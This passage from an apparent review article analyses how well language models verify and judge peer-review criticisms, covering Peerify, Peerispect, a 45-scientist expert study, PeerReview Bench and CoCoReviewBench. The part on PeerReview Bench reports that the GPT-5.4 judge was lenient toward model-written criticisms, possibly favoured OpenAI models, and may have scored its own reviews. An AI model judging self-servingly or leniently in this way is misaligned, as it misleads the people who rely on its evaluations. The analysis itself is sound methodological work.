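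The models' scores for finding disputed claims also look worse than they are, because the experts reached an F1 of only 0.29 with one another in the pilot. The models still scored lower on the same reviews, at 0.13 to 0.23. Writing criticisms from scratch tests the ability to find flaws rather than judge statements, and a criticism that differs from the reviewer's may still be good.

### Splitting, searching and labelling

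Peerispect and Peerify are successive systems by overlapping teams at the University of Toronto and Reviewerly, which offers peer-review software. Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2026), in *PEERISPECT*, present an interactive tool that highlights the evidence in the paper. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, test the same approach on a larger set of claims. Both systems work in three steps:

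1. A language model splits a review comment into atomic claims, each of which makes a single assertion and can be understood on its own. It discards opinions.
2. A search program retrieves the passages of the paper most similar to each claim.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the claim with those passages and chooses one of four labels: Supported, Partially Supported, Not Supported or Not Determined.

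Suppose a reviewer of the X-ray paper writes: "The program beats earlier ones on every dataset, but the authors trained it only once and never compared it with radiologists, which makes the paper hard to trust." The paper reports the best result on three of four datasets and five training runs, and it has no comparison with radiologists.

| Part of the comment | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
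| The program beats earlier ones on every dataset | A results table showing that it wins on three of four | Partially Supported |
| The authors trained the program only once | A sentence about five training runs | Not Supported |
| The authors never compare the program with radiologists | Passages about other comparisons | Unclear |
| The paper is hard to trust | No search, because this is an opinion | None |

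A single label for the whole comment would hide that one part is false and another is true, so splitting the comment deals with the compound criticisms that caused trouble in CLAIMCHECK. But splitting also discards the reviewer's reasoning. ReviewScore writes out the unstated premises of an argument, whereas Peerify checks only the facts the reviewer mentions. If a reviewer draws an absurd conclusion from three true facts, Peerify can label all three as Supported.

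Splitting can introduce errors. Peerispect removes hedging expressions, which can turn a cautious criticism into a bolder one. Peerify uses a small open-weight model, Qwen3 4B, for this step. When its claims were compared with a list that people had checked, 89% were correct, but it found only 59% of the claims on the list, so the pipeline would never check the rest. Another model, o4-mini, rated the extracted claims and gave them only 0.45 out of 1 for making a single assertion and 0.52 for being understandable on their own. OpenAI's larger models extracted claims better, but Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues preferred a free model that anyone can rerun.

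To search a paper, Peerify splits it into passages with a median length of 133 words. It ranks them either by the words they share with the claim (BM25) or by similarity of meaning (dense retrieval). A reranker model can then reorder the top 20 passages and keep ten. Retrieval reduces the text the judge reads from about 21,000 tokens per claim to about 2,200, but the search missed the relevant section about half the time on claims whose source was known.

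Some reviewers' claims, such as a complaint that the results don't reproduce, can't be settled from the paper. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checks a paper's own claims instead of the reviewer's, partly by running the paper's code. Leaving out the code evidence changed its verdict on 17% of claims. Peerify has only the text, so its judge should answer Not Determined when the text can't settle a claim.

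### The 800 claims and their labels

Peerify's benchmark contains 800 claims from reviews of 84 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2024. Each claim has two labels. The discussion label records how the authors responded. It is Supported if they clearly agreed with the reviewer, Partially Supported if they conceded part of the claim, Not Supported if they disagreed, and Not Determined if they didn't address it. The manuscript label records whether the claim is true according to the paper.

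GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently assigned the discussion labels from the discussion alone and the manuscript labels from the paper alone. They agreed on only 60.0% of the discussion labels and 57.4% of the manuscript labels. When they disagreed, a person chose between their answers or gave a different one.

The benchmark also has a control set of 500 claims taken from papers instead of reviews, so every claim in it is Supported by construction. Three smaller sets come from the 800 review claims. The first contains the claims whose two labels match, the second apparently contains the factual claims among those, and the third contains 300 claims that people labelled.

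| Set | Claims | Supported | Partially Supported | Not Supported | Not Determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From papers (PaperSourced) | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discussion labels (RebuttalSourced) | 800 | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Manuscript labels (LLMJudged) | 800 | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |
| Matching labels (HighAgreement) | 175 | 60 | 39 | 43 | 33 |
| Matching and factual (Verifiable-Only) | 131 | 56 | 29 | 25 | 21 |
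| Labelled by hand (Human-Verified) | 300 | 77 | 107 | 78 | 38 |

### High scores on papers, low scores on reviews

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested five models as judges, all small or inexpensive and well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model judged the claims with retrieved passages and, separately, with the full paper. The second column of the table shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. The retrieval column gives the range of accuracy over all five models and four search methods, and the last five columns give accuracy with the full paper.

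| Set | Always one label | With retrieval | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From papers | 1.00 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Discussion labels | 0.39 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Manuscript labels | 0.45 | 0.21–0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Matching labels | 0.34 | 0.26–0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
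| Matching and factual | 0.43 | 0.26–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Labelled by hand | 0.36 | 0.23–0.34 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Peerispect's results show the same gap. Its best accuracy was 0.905 on 500 claims taken from papers but 0.287 on 150 review claims, which the researchers had labelled by hand from the authors' replies. Ghorbanpour and colleagues attribute the drop to the ambiguity of real reviews. The low accuracy on review claims does little to support their statement that the two tests together offer users "practical reassurance".

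The high scores on claims from papers are weak evidence of good judgement. Every claim in that set is true, so a judge that always answered Supported would get a perfect score. With retrieval, o4-mini labelled 90% of these claims Supported, although the search had missed the source section for nearly half of them. Papers often repeat their claims in the abstract and conclusion, so other passages may have contained the evidence. If they didn't, the model must have accepted many claims without evidence.

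When the judges wrongly rejected a claim from a paper, they were usually too strict or lacked the evidence. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 of these errors by hand. In 83 cases the judge had found the right passage but required some detail to be repeated exactly, and in 54 the passage was missing. The other 13 answers were malformed. When the researchers gave o4-mini the correct paragraph directly, its accuracy rose to 0.988.

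The low scores on discussion labels are more surprising. With retrieval or the full paper, every model did worse than a judge that always answers Partially Supported. That comparison is a little harsh, because it favors a judge that would be useless. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, removes that advantage, but the models still scored only 0.25 to 0.29 on it with the full paper. Choosing labels at random would score about 0.24.

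### Whether the judge or the label is wrong

The 800 claims have two sets of labels, and comparing them can help explain why the scores are so low. If both sets measured whether the reviewer was right, they should agree on most claims, but they agree on only 175 (21.9%).

This figure is correct only if the set of 175 includes every claim with matching labels. It does, since Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues define the set as all claims whose final labels are equal, and they report 21.9% agreement across the whole benchmark.

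The agreement expected by chance, calculated as for Cohen's kappa, is almost as high:

$$p_e = \frac{217 \cdot 207 + 310 \cdot 93 + 189 \cdot 141 + 84 \cdot 359}{800^2} \approx 20.4\%$$

Chance alone would therefore produce about 163 matches, only 12 fewer than the actual number, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. The matches are also spread over the labels much as expected by chance. The two sets agree on Not Supported for 43 claims, against 33 expected, and the actual and expected counts differ by less than five for each of the other labels.

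The 359 claims marked Not Determined in the manuscript labels don't account for all the disagreement. Both sets give a definite label to 390 claims and agree on 142 of them, or 36%. The expected rate is roughly 32%, assuming that the labels are distributed among these claims as they are overall.

The manuscript and discussion labels are thus nearly unrelated, and a judge can't do well on both. A judge that reproduced every manuscript label would score 0.219 on the discussion labels, slightly below the worst model in the test. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a low score on the discussion labels about how well a judge reads the paper.

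The models' answers support this. An earlier draft of *Peerify* shows how often each model chose each label. At those frequencies, o4-mini would match about 22% of the discussion labels and 26% of the manuscript labels by chance. With the full paper, it matched 25% and 44%. It clearly found something in the papers that the manuscript labels also reflect, but its answers had hardly any connection with how the authors replied. GPT-5-mini shows a similar pattern, but its results are less informative because it also helped produce the labels.

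The labels can differ for good reasons. Suppose a reviewer correctly complains that the X-ray paper uses images from only two hospitals, and the authors reply that they have now added a third. The manuscript label should be Supported, but the discussion label could be Partially Supported, because the authors conceded something, or Not Supported, because they supplied new evidence. Authors can also wrongly dispute or accept a criticism, which is why Du and colleagues didn't rely on authors' responses alone.

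About 65% of the claims concern accepted papers, and Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues don't say whether they used the version the reviewers had read. If they used the final version, some correct criticisms would look false because the authors had since revised the paper to address them.

These reasons explain why the labels often differ, but not why they are almost unrelated. Authors should still concede true criticisms more often than false ones. Either they concede both at nearly the same rate, or many of the labels are wrong.

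### What the human audit covers

Peerify's main evidence for its labels is an audit of 300 claims. Two annotators trained in computer science labelled the claims independently, with a kappa of about 0.96, and then settled their disagreements. The benchmark's labels matched theirs on 271 claims, or 90.3%. If both sets of labels matched the annotators' that often, they could hardly disagree with each other as much as they do.

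The audit covers only the discussion labels. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues write that they drew the 300 claims from the discussion-labelled set, although the caption of their results table refers to manuscript labels. The caption is wrong, because the table contains 117 claims with the benchmark label Partially Supported, and only 93 of all 800 claims have that manuscript label. The mix of labels in the table is also close to that of the discussion labels.

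The audit therefore shows that people and models can agree on how authors responded to a criticism, which does not establish whether the criticism was correct. So the models' low scores on the hand-labelled claims, 0.23 to 0.38, measure how well they judge criticisms no better than their scores on the other discussion labels do, although Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues call the hand-labelled scores the cleanest estimate available.

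The 90.3% figure also doesn't measure how well a model does alone. A person had already decided the label for the 40% of the 800 claims on which the two models disagreed, so the audit partly compares one human judgment with another. GPT-5-mini's own answers matched the final discussion labels about 80% of the time.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues observe that giving judges the full paper barely improves their scores on Peerify's hand-labelled claims, and they conclude that the judges' reasoning is at fault, not the search. But improving either one wouldn't help much if the answer depends on what a paper's authors wrote later. They also report that the labelling models disagreed slightly more often about objective claims than subjective ones (41.4% against 38.2%), which they attribute to the difficulty of finding one fact in a long manuscript. But those models saw only the discussion, and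 with so few claims, the difference could easily be chance.

The manuscript labels are closer to what a meta-reviewer wants to know, but nobody has audited them in this way. The best result on them is 0.514, by o4-mini with dense retrieval, compared with 0.449 for always answering Not Determined. The model's macro-F1 of 0.454 is well above the score for guessing, so it has some ability to check claims against the paper. We can't tell how much without knowing how many of the labels are right.

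### Claims that something is missing

Reviewers often complain that a paper leaves something out, such as a comparison with an existing method. A system that works by finding evidence is poorly suited to checking these claims. It can refute one by finding the comparison in the paper, but no passage can confirm that the comparison is missing, since it might be elsewhere.

Retrieval makes this worse. Suppose that the X-ray paper is equally likely to include a comparison with radiologists or not, and that the search finds such a comparison 53% of the time when it exists. This was the best rate for claims taken from papers, with ten passages. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the comparison is really missing rises only from 50% to 68%:

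$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.47} \approx 68\%$$

A judge with the full paper is in a better position, provided it reads everything carefully, including the appendices.

Peerify's instructions add to the problem. The models that produced the manuscript labels were told to answer Supported if a reviewer says a comparison is missing and the paper omits it. The judges received different instructions that lacked this example. They were told to answer Not Supported when "the asserted content is demonstrably absent", and Not Determined when the relevant evidence is absent and nothing contradicts the claim. A judge that correctly finds no comparison with radiologists in the X-ray paper could therefore reasonably choose any of three labels, but only Supported would count as correct.

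This may have lowered the scores considerably. According to the earlier draft, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered Not Supported for 42%, 46% and 60% of the review claims, but that label makes up only 24% of the discussion labels and 18% of the manuscript labels. Some of the excess could come from true claims of absence, but the models may also have been too strict with reviewers' claims. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 800 claims are about something missing, or how well the judges did on them. CLAIMCHECK excludes such criticisms, so it doesn't provide this information either.

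A clearer procedure would be for the judge to search the whole paper for a comparison with radiologists. If it found one, it could reject the reviewer's claim and show the meta-reviewer the passage. If it found none, it could only list where it had looked, and the meta-reviewer would have to decide whether the search had been thorough enough.

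## The Nature-family study: AI judges compared with 45 scientists

Graduate students labelled the review points in ReviewScore, and Peerify's labels came from authors' replies and language models. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, published in May 2026, 45 scientists labelled review points for papers they felt qualified to assess. CMU Paper Reviewer is a free program that comments on manuscripts before submission. Its developers wanted to know how good such comments are and whether language models could judge them in place of scientists.

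### Rating 2,960 criticisms

The study covers 82 papers from Nature-family journals: 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in the health sciences. The researchers took the first-round comments of up to three human reviewers per paper from the journals' published reports and split them by hand into individual criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same early version of the papers. As agents, they could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. The researchers told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, limited to major issues and backed by quotations.

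About half of the scientists were faculty members. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or a little over four hours each time one of them assessed a paper. For each criticism, they answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? A scientist with even a slight doubt had to answer no, and the questions stopped there.
2. Is it significant? A significant criticism helps to improve the paper. A marginal one, such as a note about a typo, may stay in the review, and an insignificant one should go.
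3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence? The scientists skipped this question for insignificant criticisms.

After rating the criticisms, each scientist picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages over papers. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | All three standards |
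|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were correct less often than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2, at 86.2%, was about halfway between the top-rated and lowest-rated humans. The gap between those two is probably exaggerated, because the same scientist rated the criticisms and chose the best and worst reviewers, and was unlikely to choose as best a reviewer whose criticisms they had just marked as wrong.

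The instructions explain much of GPT-5.2's lead in the last column. The models had to stick to a few major issues, while the human reviewers could also list small corrections, which count against them here. Averaging by paper doesn't remove this imbalance, although the researchers argue that it does. It gives each paper equal weight, but a reviewer who adds five typo corrections to five serious criticisms still drops to 50%. By the published counts, the top-rated human made about ten criticisms per paper, of which roughly 5.0 met all three standards, while GPT-5.2 made about four, of which roughly 2.4 did.

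The scientists could also see which reviews came from models, and this may have influenced their ratings in either direction.

### Field norms and details the models missed

The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses in the models' reviews. The largest group, with 54 comments, concerns the models' ignorance of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that research teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internally and that nobody expects a paper to include them. A judge that only compared the criticism with the paper would find it accurate and, without knowledge of the field, would miss that it is beside the point.

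In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had wrongly described something as missing from the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China didn't correct for a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper describes a calibration procedure for that bias. The researchers attribute such errors to the way the agents summarise earlier material in long sessions, which can lose details, but the comments alone can't confirm that explanation.

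Another 46 comments are about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Out-of-scope requests were already the most common fault of model-written reviews in ReviewCritique, which used models about two years older.

### Language models in the scientists' place

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated all 908 criticisms. The researchers used these criticisms to test three newer models as judges: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge worked as an agent with access to the paper's text, figures, supplementary files and code, and rated all of a paper's criticisms in one session.

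The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts. In each cell, the first figure is agreement with the expert whose ratings served as the reference, and the second is agreement with the other expert.

| Judge | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% / 85.3% | 56.7% / 62.3% | 85.6% / 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% / 82.4% | 56.9% / 64.5% | 85.3% / 91.1% |
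| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% / 82.9% | 54.0% / 61.6% | 87.4% / 93.3% |

The researchers conclude that the models come close to the level of agreement between two humans, and use this result to justify an automated benchmark. The figures support the comparison, but whether this level of agreement makes a good judge depends on how often the experts found anything wrong.

### How 85.8% agreement gives a kappa of 0.28

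Both experts called 743 of the 908 criticisms correct, and both called 36 incorrect. They disagreed about the other 129, so their observed agreement was 85.8% (779 of 908). Of their 1,816 ratings, 201 (11.1%) were "incorrect".

Cohen's kappa also requires each expert's own rate. If both used the label 11.1% of the time, the calculation is

$$p_e = 0.111^2 + 0.889^2 \approx 0.803, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.858-0.803}{1-0.803} \approx 0.28$$

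Gwet's AC1 uses the average rate directly:

$$p_\gamma = 2 \cdot 0.111 \cdot 0.889 \approx 0.197, \qquad AC_1 = \frac{0.858-0.197}{1-0.197} \approx 0.82$$

Both results match the published values. They differ so much because the agreement expected by chance is 80% under kappa and only 20% under AC1. The researchers prefer AC1 and describe the agreement on correctness as almost perfect, following the Landis and Koch scale.

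That description is misleading for anyone who wants to find the incorrect criticisms. When one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only 36% of the time. The figure was 20% for criticisms by human reviewers and 54% for criticisms by models. Kappa was also lower for the human-written criticisms (0.12) than for the model-written ones (0.47), while AC1 was nearly the same (0.81 and 0.84). The models stated their points in a fixed format with quotations, which may have made their errors easier to identify. The scientists also had no practice rounds like those held before the labelling in LazyReview.

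### A judge that approves everything

A judge that called all 908 criticisms correct without reading them would, on average, agree with each of the two experts 88.9% of the time. That is higher than the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 (86.6%), GPT-5.4 (82.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.2%), and higher than the experts' agreement with each other (85.8%).

The other two ratings have the same problem. Always answering that the evidence is "sufficient" would match the experts about 93% of the time, based on rates implied by the published agreement figures, while the models averaged between 88% and 90%. On significance, always answering "significant" would match the experts about 55% of the time if these 27 papers resemble the rest, and the models averaged between 58% and 61%.

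A model can therefore reach the human level of agreement without being able to recognise a bad criticism, so these percentages can't establish whether the models have that ability. The experts also score lower than the same careless judge on correctness, but that isn't evidence that they hadn't read the papers.

The three models also agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On significance, any two of them gave the same rating 85% to 89% of the time, so a conference that used all three would gain little over using one. The models may have a common view of what matters in a paper, but they also had the same prompt, which defines "significant" broadly and lists missing statistics and missing details about methods as typically significant. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' common standard is better or worse than the experts'.

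The researchers also asked the models to predict both experts' ratings of each criticism, including where the experts would disagree. Accurate predictions could help a meta-reviewer decide when to get a second opinion. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly among ten possible outcomes 44.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 30.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Both scored below the 32.8% that would come from always predicting the most common outcome, in which the experts agree that the criticism is correct but disagree about its significance.

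### How many incorrect criticisms GPT-5.4 found

The researchers went through GPT-5.4's errors by hand. Of the 36 criticisms that both experts called incorrect, GPT-5.4 rejected 23 and accepted 13. Of the 743 that both called correct, it rejected 41. Its recall was 64%, its precision 36% and its F1 46%. Rejecting everything would give an F1 of 9%, so GPT-5.4 can tell some incorrect criticisms from correct ones. But nearly two thirds of its rejections were wrong, even in these clear cases, where the experts agreed.

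The real result may be worse, because the 54 errors in this analysis are inconsistent with the agreement figures. When the experts disagree about a criticism, a judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" must match exactly one of them. The 129 disputed criticisms therefore account for 129 of GPT-5.4's matches, and the remaining matches imply about 97 errors on the 779 undisputed ones. Missing answers might explain the difference. If GPT-5.4 made 97 errors but accepted only 13 bad criticisms, its precision would be about 21%.

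There is no such breakdown for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the three on correctness. The same calculation gives it about 57 errors on the undisputed criticisms, compared with 36 for a judge that always answers "correct".

In many of its wrong rejections, GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that answered part of a criticism and treated the whole criticism as refuted. One reviewer asked the authors to state the number of observations behind each analysis in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 replied that the paper usually gives the number in the text. Both experts accepted the criticism because the reviewer's complaint was that the paper didn't do this consistently. Similarly, if a reviewer of the X-ray paper asked for a comparison with radiologists at several hospitals, the judge might find a comparison at one hospital and reject the request.

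Most of the bad criticisms that GPT-5.4 accepted contained precise technical language. For instance, an AI reviewer claimed that certain correlations were mathematically impossible to estimate from relative quantities. The problem is real, but the paper had a method for dealing with it. GPT-5.4 accepted the criticism, apparently because the principle was sound.

GPT-5.4's significance ratings also did not always account for field norms. A battery paper reported efficiencies slightly above 100% without properly estimating their uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rated this a significant problem, but both experts rated it insignificant because such values are a well-known measurement artefact in that field.

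Rating all the criticisms of a paper in one session caused further errors. On one paper, GPT-5.4 rejected some of a reviewer's comments as being about the wrong manuscript, which seems to have been correct, but then rejected others for the same reason even though they were about the right one. However, Song and colleagues found that judging a review's comments together improved GPT-5.5's scores when it didn't reason first, so whether to judge comments together may depend on the model and the set-up.

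The researchers also report that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human reviewers than with models when it judged correctness. They note that 29 of the 41 correct criticisms it rejected came from people, and 10 of the 13 incorrect ones it accepted came from models. But people also wrote most of the correct criticisms (470 of 743), and models wrote most of the incorrect ones (25 of 36). GPT-5.4 rejected 6.2% of the correct criticisms from people and 4.4% of those from models. It accepted 3 of the 11 incorrect criticisms from people and 10 of the 25 from models. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

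### PeerReview Bench and the experts' verdicts

The researchers built PeerReview Bench to test new AI reviewers without another 469 hours of expert work. It uses 78 of the 82 papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that an AI judge rates as correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the expert-approved human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. GPT-5.4 classifies whether two criticisms match, and it was correct on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

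Three of the reviewing models have both expert ratings and a benchmark score, so their results can be compared directly:

| Reviewing model | Approved by experts | Benchmark precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | +28.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | +22.4 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | +3.2 points |

The choice of papers can't explain the difference for GPT-5.2. The researchers left out four papers because no human criticism of them met all three standards. Even if the experts had rejected everything GPT-5.2 wrote about those four, leaving them out would raise its average only from 60% to about 63%.

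The criticisms themselves may differ more. The benchmark used a later version of the agent software, so the models probably wrote new reviews. But the researchers say the update didn't affect the prompt or the agents' behaviour, and each model made almost as many criticisms per paper as before. It is hard to see how the quality of GPT-5.2's reviews could have risen by nearly 30 points while the quality of Gemini 3.0 Pro's stayed the same.

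When defining the benchmark, the researchers don't say which model rates the criticisms. It is probably GPT-5.4, which they used for the error analysis and for a separate experiment on filtering reviews.

The filtering experiment provides a better test of leniency, because GPT-5.4 and the experts rated the same criticisms. It covers 53 papers with three human and three model reviews each. The researchers report how many criticisms remained after GPT-5.4 removed those it considered below standard, and how many of these the experts had rejected. From those averages, one can calculate the approval rates:

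| Criticisms written by | Approved by experts | Approved by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's approval of those experts approved | GPT-5.4's approval of those experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 46% | 58% | 36% |
| Models | 59% | 74% | 79% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 was about 15 points more lenient than the experts towards model-written criticisms. It approved two thirds of those the experts had rejected, so its approval is weak evidence that an expert would agree. It approved human-written criticisms at close to the experts' overall rate, but often approved different ones.

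These results therefore show that GPT-5.4 is lenient towards model-written criticisms, but only on average across the three reviewing models. This leniency probably explains much of the gap in PeerReview Bench. The three models' average precision there is 73%, almost the same as the 74% that GPT-5.4 approved in the filtering experiment.

The precision scores on PeerReview Bench suggest but do not establish that GPT-5.4, as a judge, favours OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and the small GPT-5.4-mini have the three highest scores of the 12 models, and GPT-5.4-mini's 86.6% is well above the 71.5% of the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. But the GPT models also make the fewest criticisms among the models with high precision, and might choose them more carefully. Testing for this preference would require GPT-5.4's approval rate for each reviewing model on criticisms that experts had also rated.

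The instructions may have added to the leniency. The experts had to reject a criticism if they had a slight doubt about its main point. The AI judge had to accept a criticism if its core concern was valid, even when a supporting claim was wrong. It also had to argue against its initial verdict. It could then change a rejection to an acceptance, but its prompt gave it no option to do the reverse. These rules applied equally to human criticisms, so they don't explain why GPT-5.4 was lenient mainly towards models.

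These problems also affect the program's advertised performance. CMU Paper Reviewer reports a precision of 95.5% with 4.7 criticisms per paper, but the two figures belong to different versions. The GPT-5.4 version has a precision of 95.5% and makes 7.35 criticisms per paper. The Claude Opus 4.7 version makes 4.7 criticisms per paper, with a precision of 71.5%. If GPT-5.4 is also the judge, the 95.5% comes from GPT-5.4 judging its own reviews.

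### CoCoReviewBench: removing disputed comments

PeerReview Bench measures recall against human criticisms that experts approved, which keeps most bad criticisms out of the reference set but requires a lot of expert time. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) filters criticisms using the discussion that follows a review, and covers 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS.

Their software, a series of language models with separate tasks, splits the reviews into single opinions and groups those about the same point. It then looks for disputes between two reviewers or between a reviewer and the authors. It uses the meta-review to decide who was right, and removes the losing opinion if it came from a reviewer. If several opinions remain in a group, it keeps the longest. Of about 115,900 groups, 108,600 still had an opinion to serve as a reference, so the process eliminated about 6% of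 them.

The software identified most of the errors from disputes between reviewers and authors. It found at least one mistaken reviewer opinion this way in 75.7% of papers, compared with 22.1% for disputes between reviewers. In the X-ray example, the authors would reply that they had trained the program five times. If this reply were accepted in the meta-review, the reviewer's claim about a single run would be removed from the reference set.

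PhD students in machine learning checked the software's results for a sample of 50 papers. They judged the results to be 81.4% accurate for disputes between reviewers, but only 66.8% accurate for disputes between reviewers and authors. For disputes with authors, accuracy was 79.8% on accepted papers and 50.0% on rejected ones, which is no better than chance if each decision is a choice between the reviewer and the authors.

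Deng and colleagues explain that the students tended to side with the reviewer when the meta-review was negative overall, especially if it gave no detailed reasons on the disputed point. The software must then have sided with the authors more often than the students did. This would remove sound criticisms from the reference set, mainly for papers with serious problems.

Meta-reviews are often too general to settle a dispute over a detail. When GPT-5-Mini rated how well they covered the main disputes, the average was 2.58 out of 5 for papers with one to four detected errors and 2.85 for papers with more. Deng and colleagues therefore describe meta-reviews as a coarse signal. The method also can't find an error that nobody disputed, so a mistaken criticism stays in the reference set if authors reply to it politely or not at all.

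A reference set made this way also changes what "correctness" means. In CoCoReviewBench, Deng and colleagues score an AI reviewer's correctness by how well its comments agree with the remaining human comments on the same aspect of the paper. GPT-5.2 scored 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for a randomly chosen human reviewer, whereas the 45 scientists found it less correct than the top-rated human. Both results can be right, since a random reviewer is easier to beat than the best one. But the scientists checked GPT-5.2's criticisms against the papers, while CoCoReviewBench measured its agreement with reviewer comments that nobody had successfully disputed.

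## Altered papers and reviews: testing whether judgements are consistent

The scientists in the Nature-family study often disagreed with one another, so a mismatch between a model and an expert didn't always mean the model was wrong. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing one thing in a paper or review and comparing a model's judgements before and after. They only need to know whether the change should affect the judgement, not which judgement is right.

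A reviewer might write that the program in the X-ray paper was trained only once, when the paper reports five runs. A judge should flag that sentence. If a researcher edits the paper to report a single run, the sentence becomes true and the judge should stop flagging it. If the researcher instead rephrases the sentence without changing its meaning, the judge should still flag it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language models as judges, includes both edits that reverse the correct label and changes to layout, wording or length that leave it the same.

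Such tests measure three properties. A judge is repeatable if it gives the same judgement each time for identical input. It is stable if rewording or other irrelevant changes don't affect its judgement. It is sensitive if its judgement changes when a real defect appears or disappears. A judge that approves every statement is perfectly repeatable and stable but has no sensitivity, so good results on the first two properties mean little without the third.

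### Repeated judgements of the same text

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a judge gives its usual label 90% of the time. Two runs on the same statement will then give different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If rewording the statements changes 20% of the labels, nearly all of those changes could come from this randomness.

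The noise can be large. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review papers and score them from 1 to 10. Over ten runs on identical input, the scores had a spread of about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. A one-point difference between two papers may therefore be noise.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tested six models on 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review. Average scores were stable across repeated runs, but the scores of individual papers weren't, and changing the prompt had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. For example, the correlation between Qwen3.6-35B's scores and the closest human score averaged 0.28 over five prompts and was 0.39 for the best prompt. Repeated runs changed these correlations by only about 0.02 or 0.03.

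*APRES* (2026) reports that a model run twice with a fixed rubric makes more consistent decisions to accept or reject papers than human reviewers do. In a NeurIPS experiment that Hatzel and colleagues describe, one committee rejected about half the papers that another had accepted. But the two committees consisted of different people, and running one model twice is more like asking the same person twice, so the comparison favours the model.

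A repeatable judge can also be wrong in the same way every time. When Du and colleagues gave GPT-4 two different prompts, it often made the same mistakes with both. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated each answer in a set three times. Llama 3 8B was exactly consistent in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, but Llama's scores agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did.

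*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows the same problem with 14 models that chose the better of two answers. On one of the two test sets, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 between runs. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 2.0% of the items and Qwen 3 8B on 36.7%.

Repeatability measured on one version of a model may not carry over to the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) finds that verdicts on the same papers drift between versions, and recommends version control for any system in use. A conference that updates its judge after testing it would need to test the new version.

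### Wording and author names

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested stability by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, producing four versions of each. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded, and the other two in whether the English resembled that of native or non-native speakers. The researchers told the model to leave the scientific content alone and not to introduce grammatical mistakes.

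All six reviewing models gave better evaluations to the confident versions. The difference between native and non-native English had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

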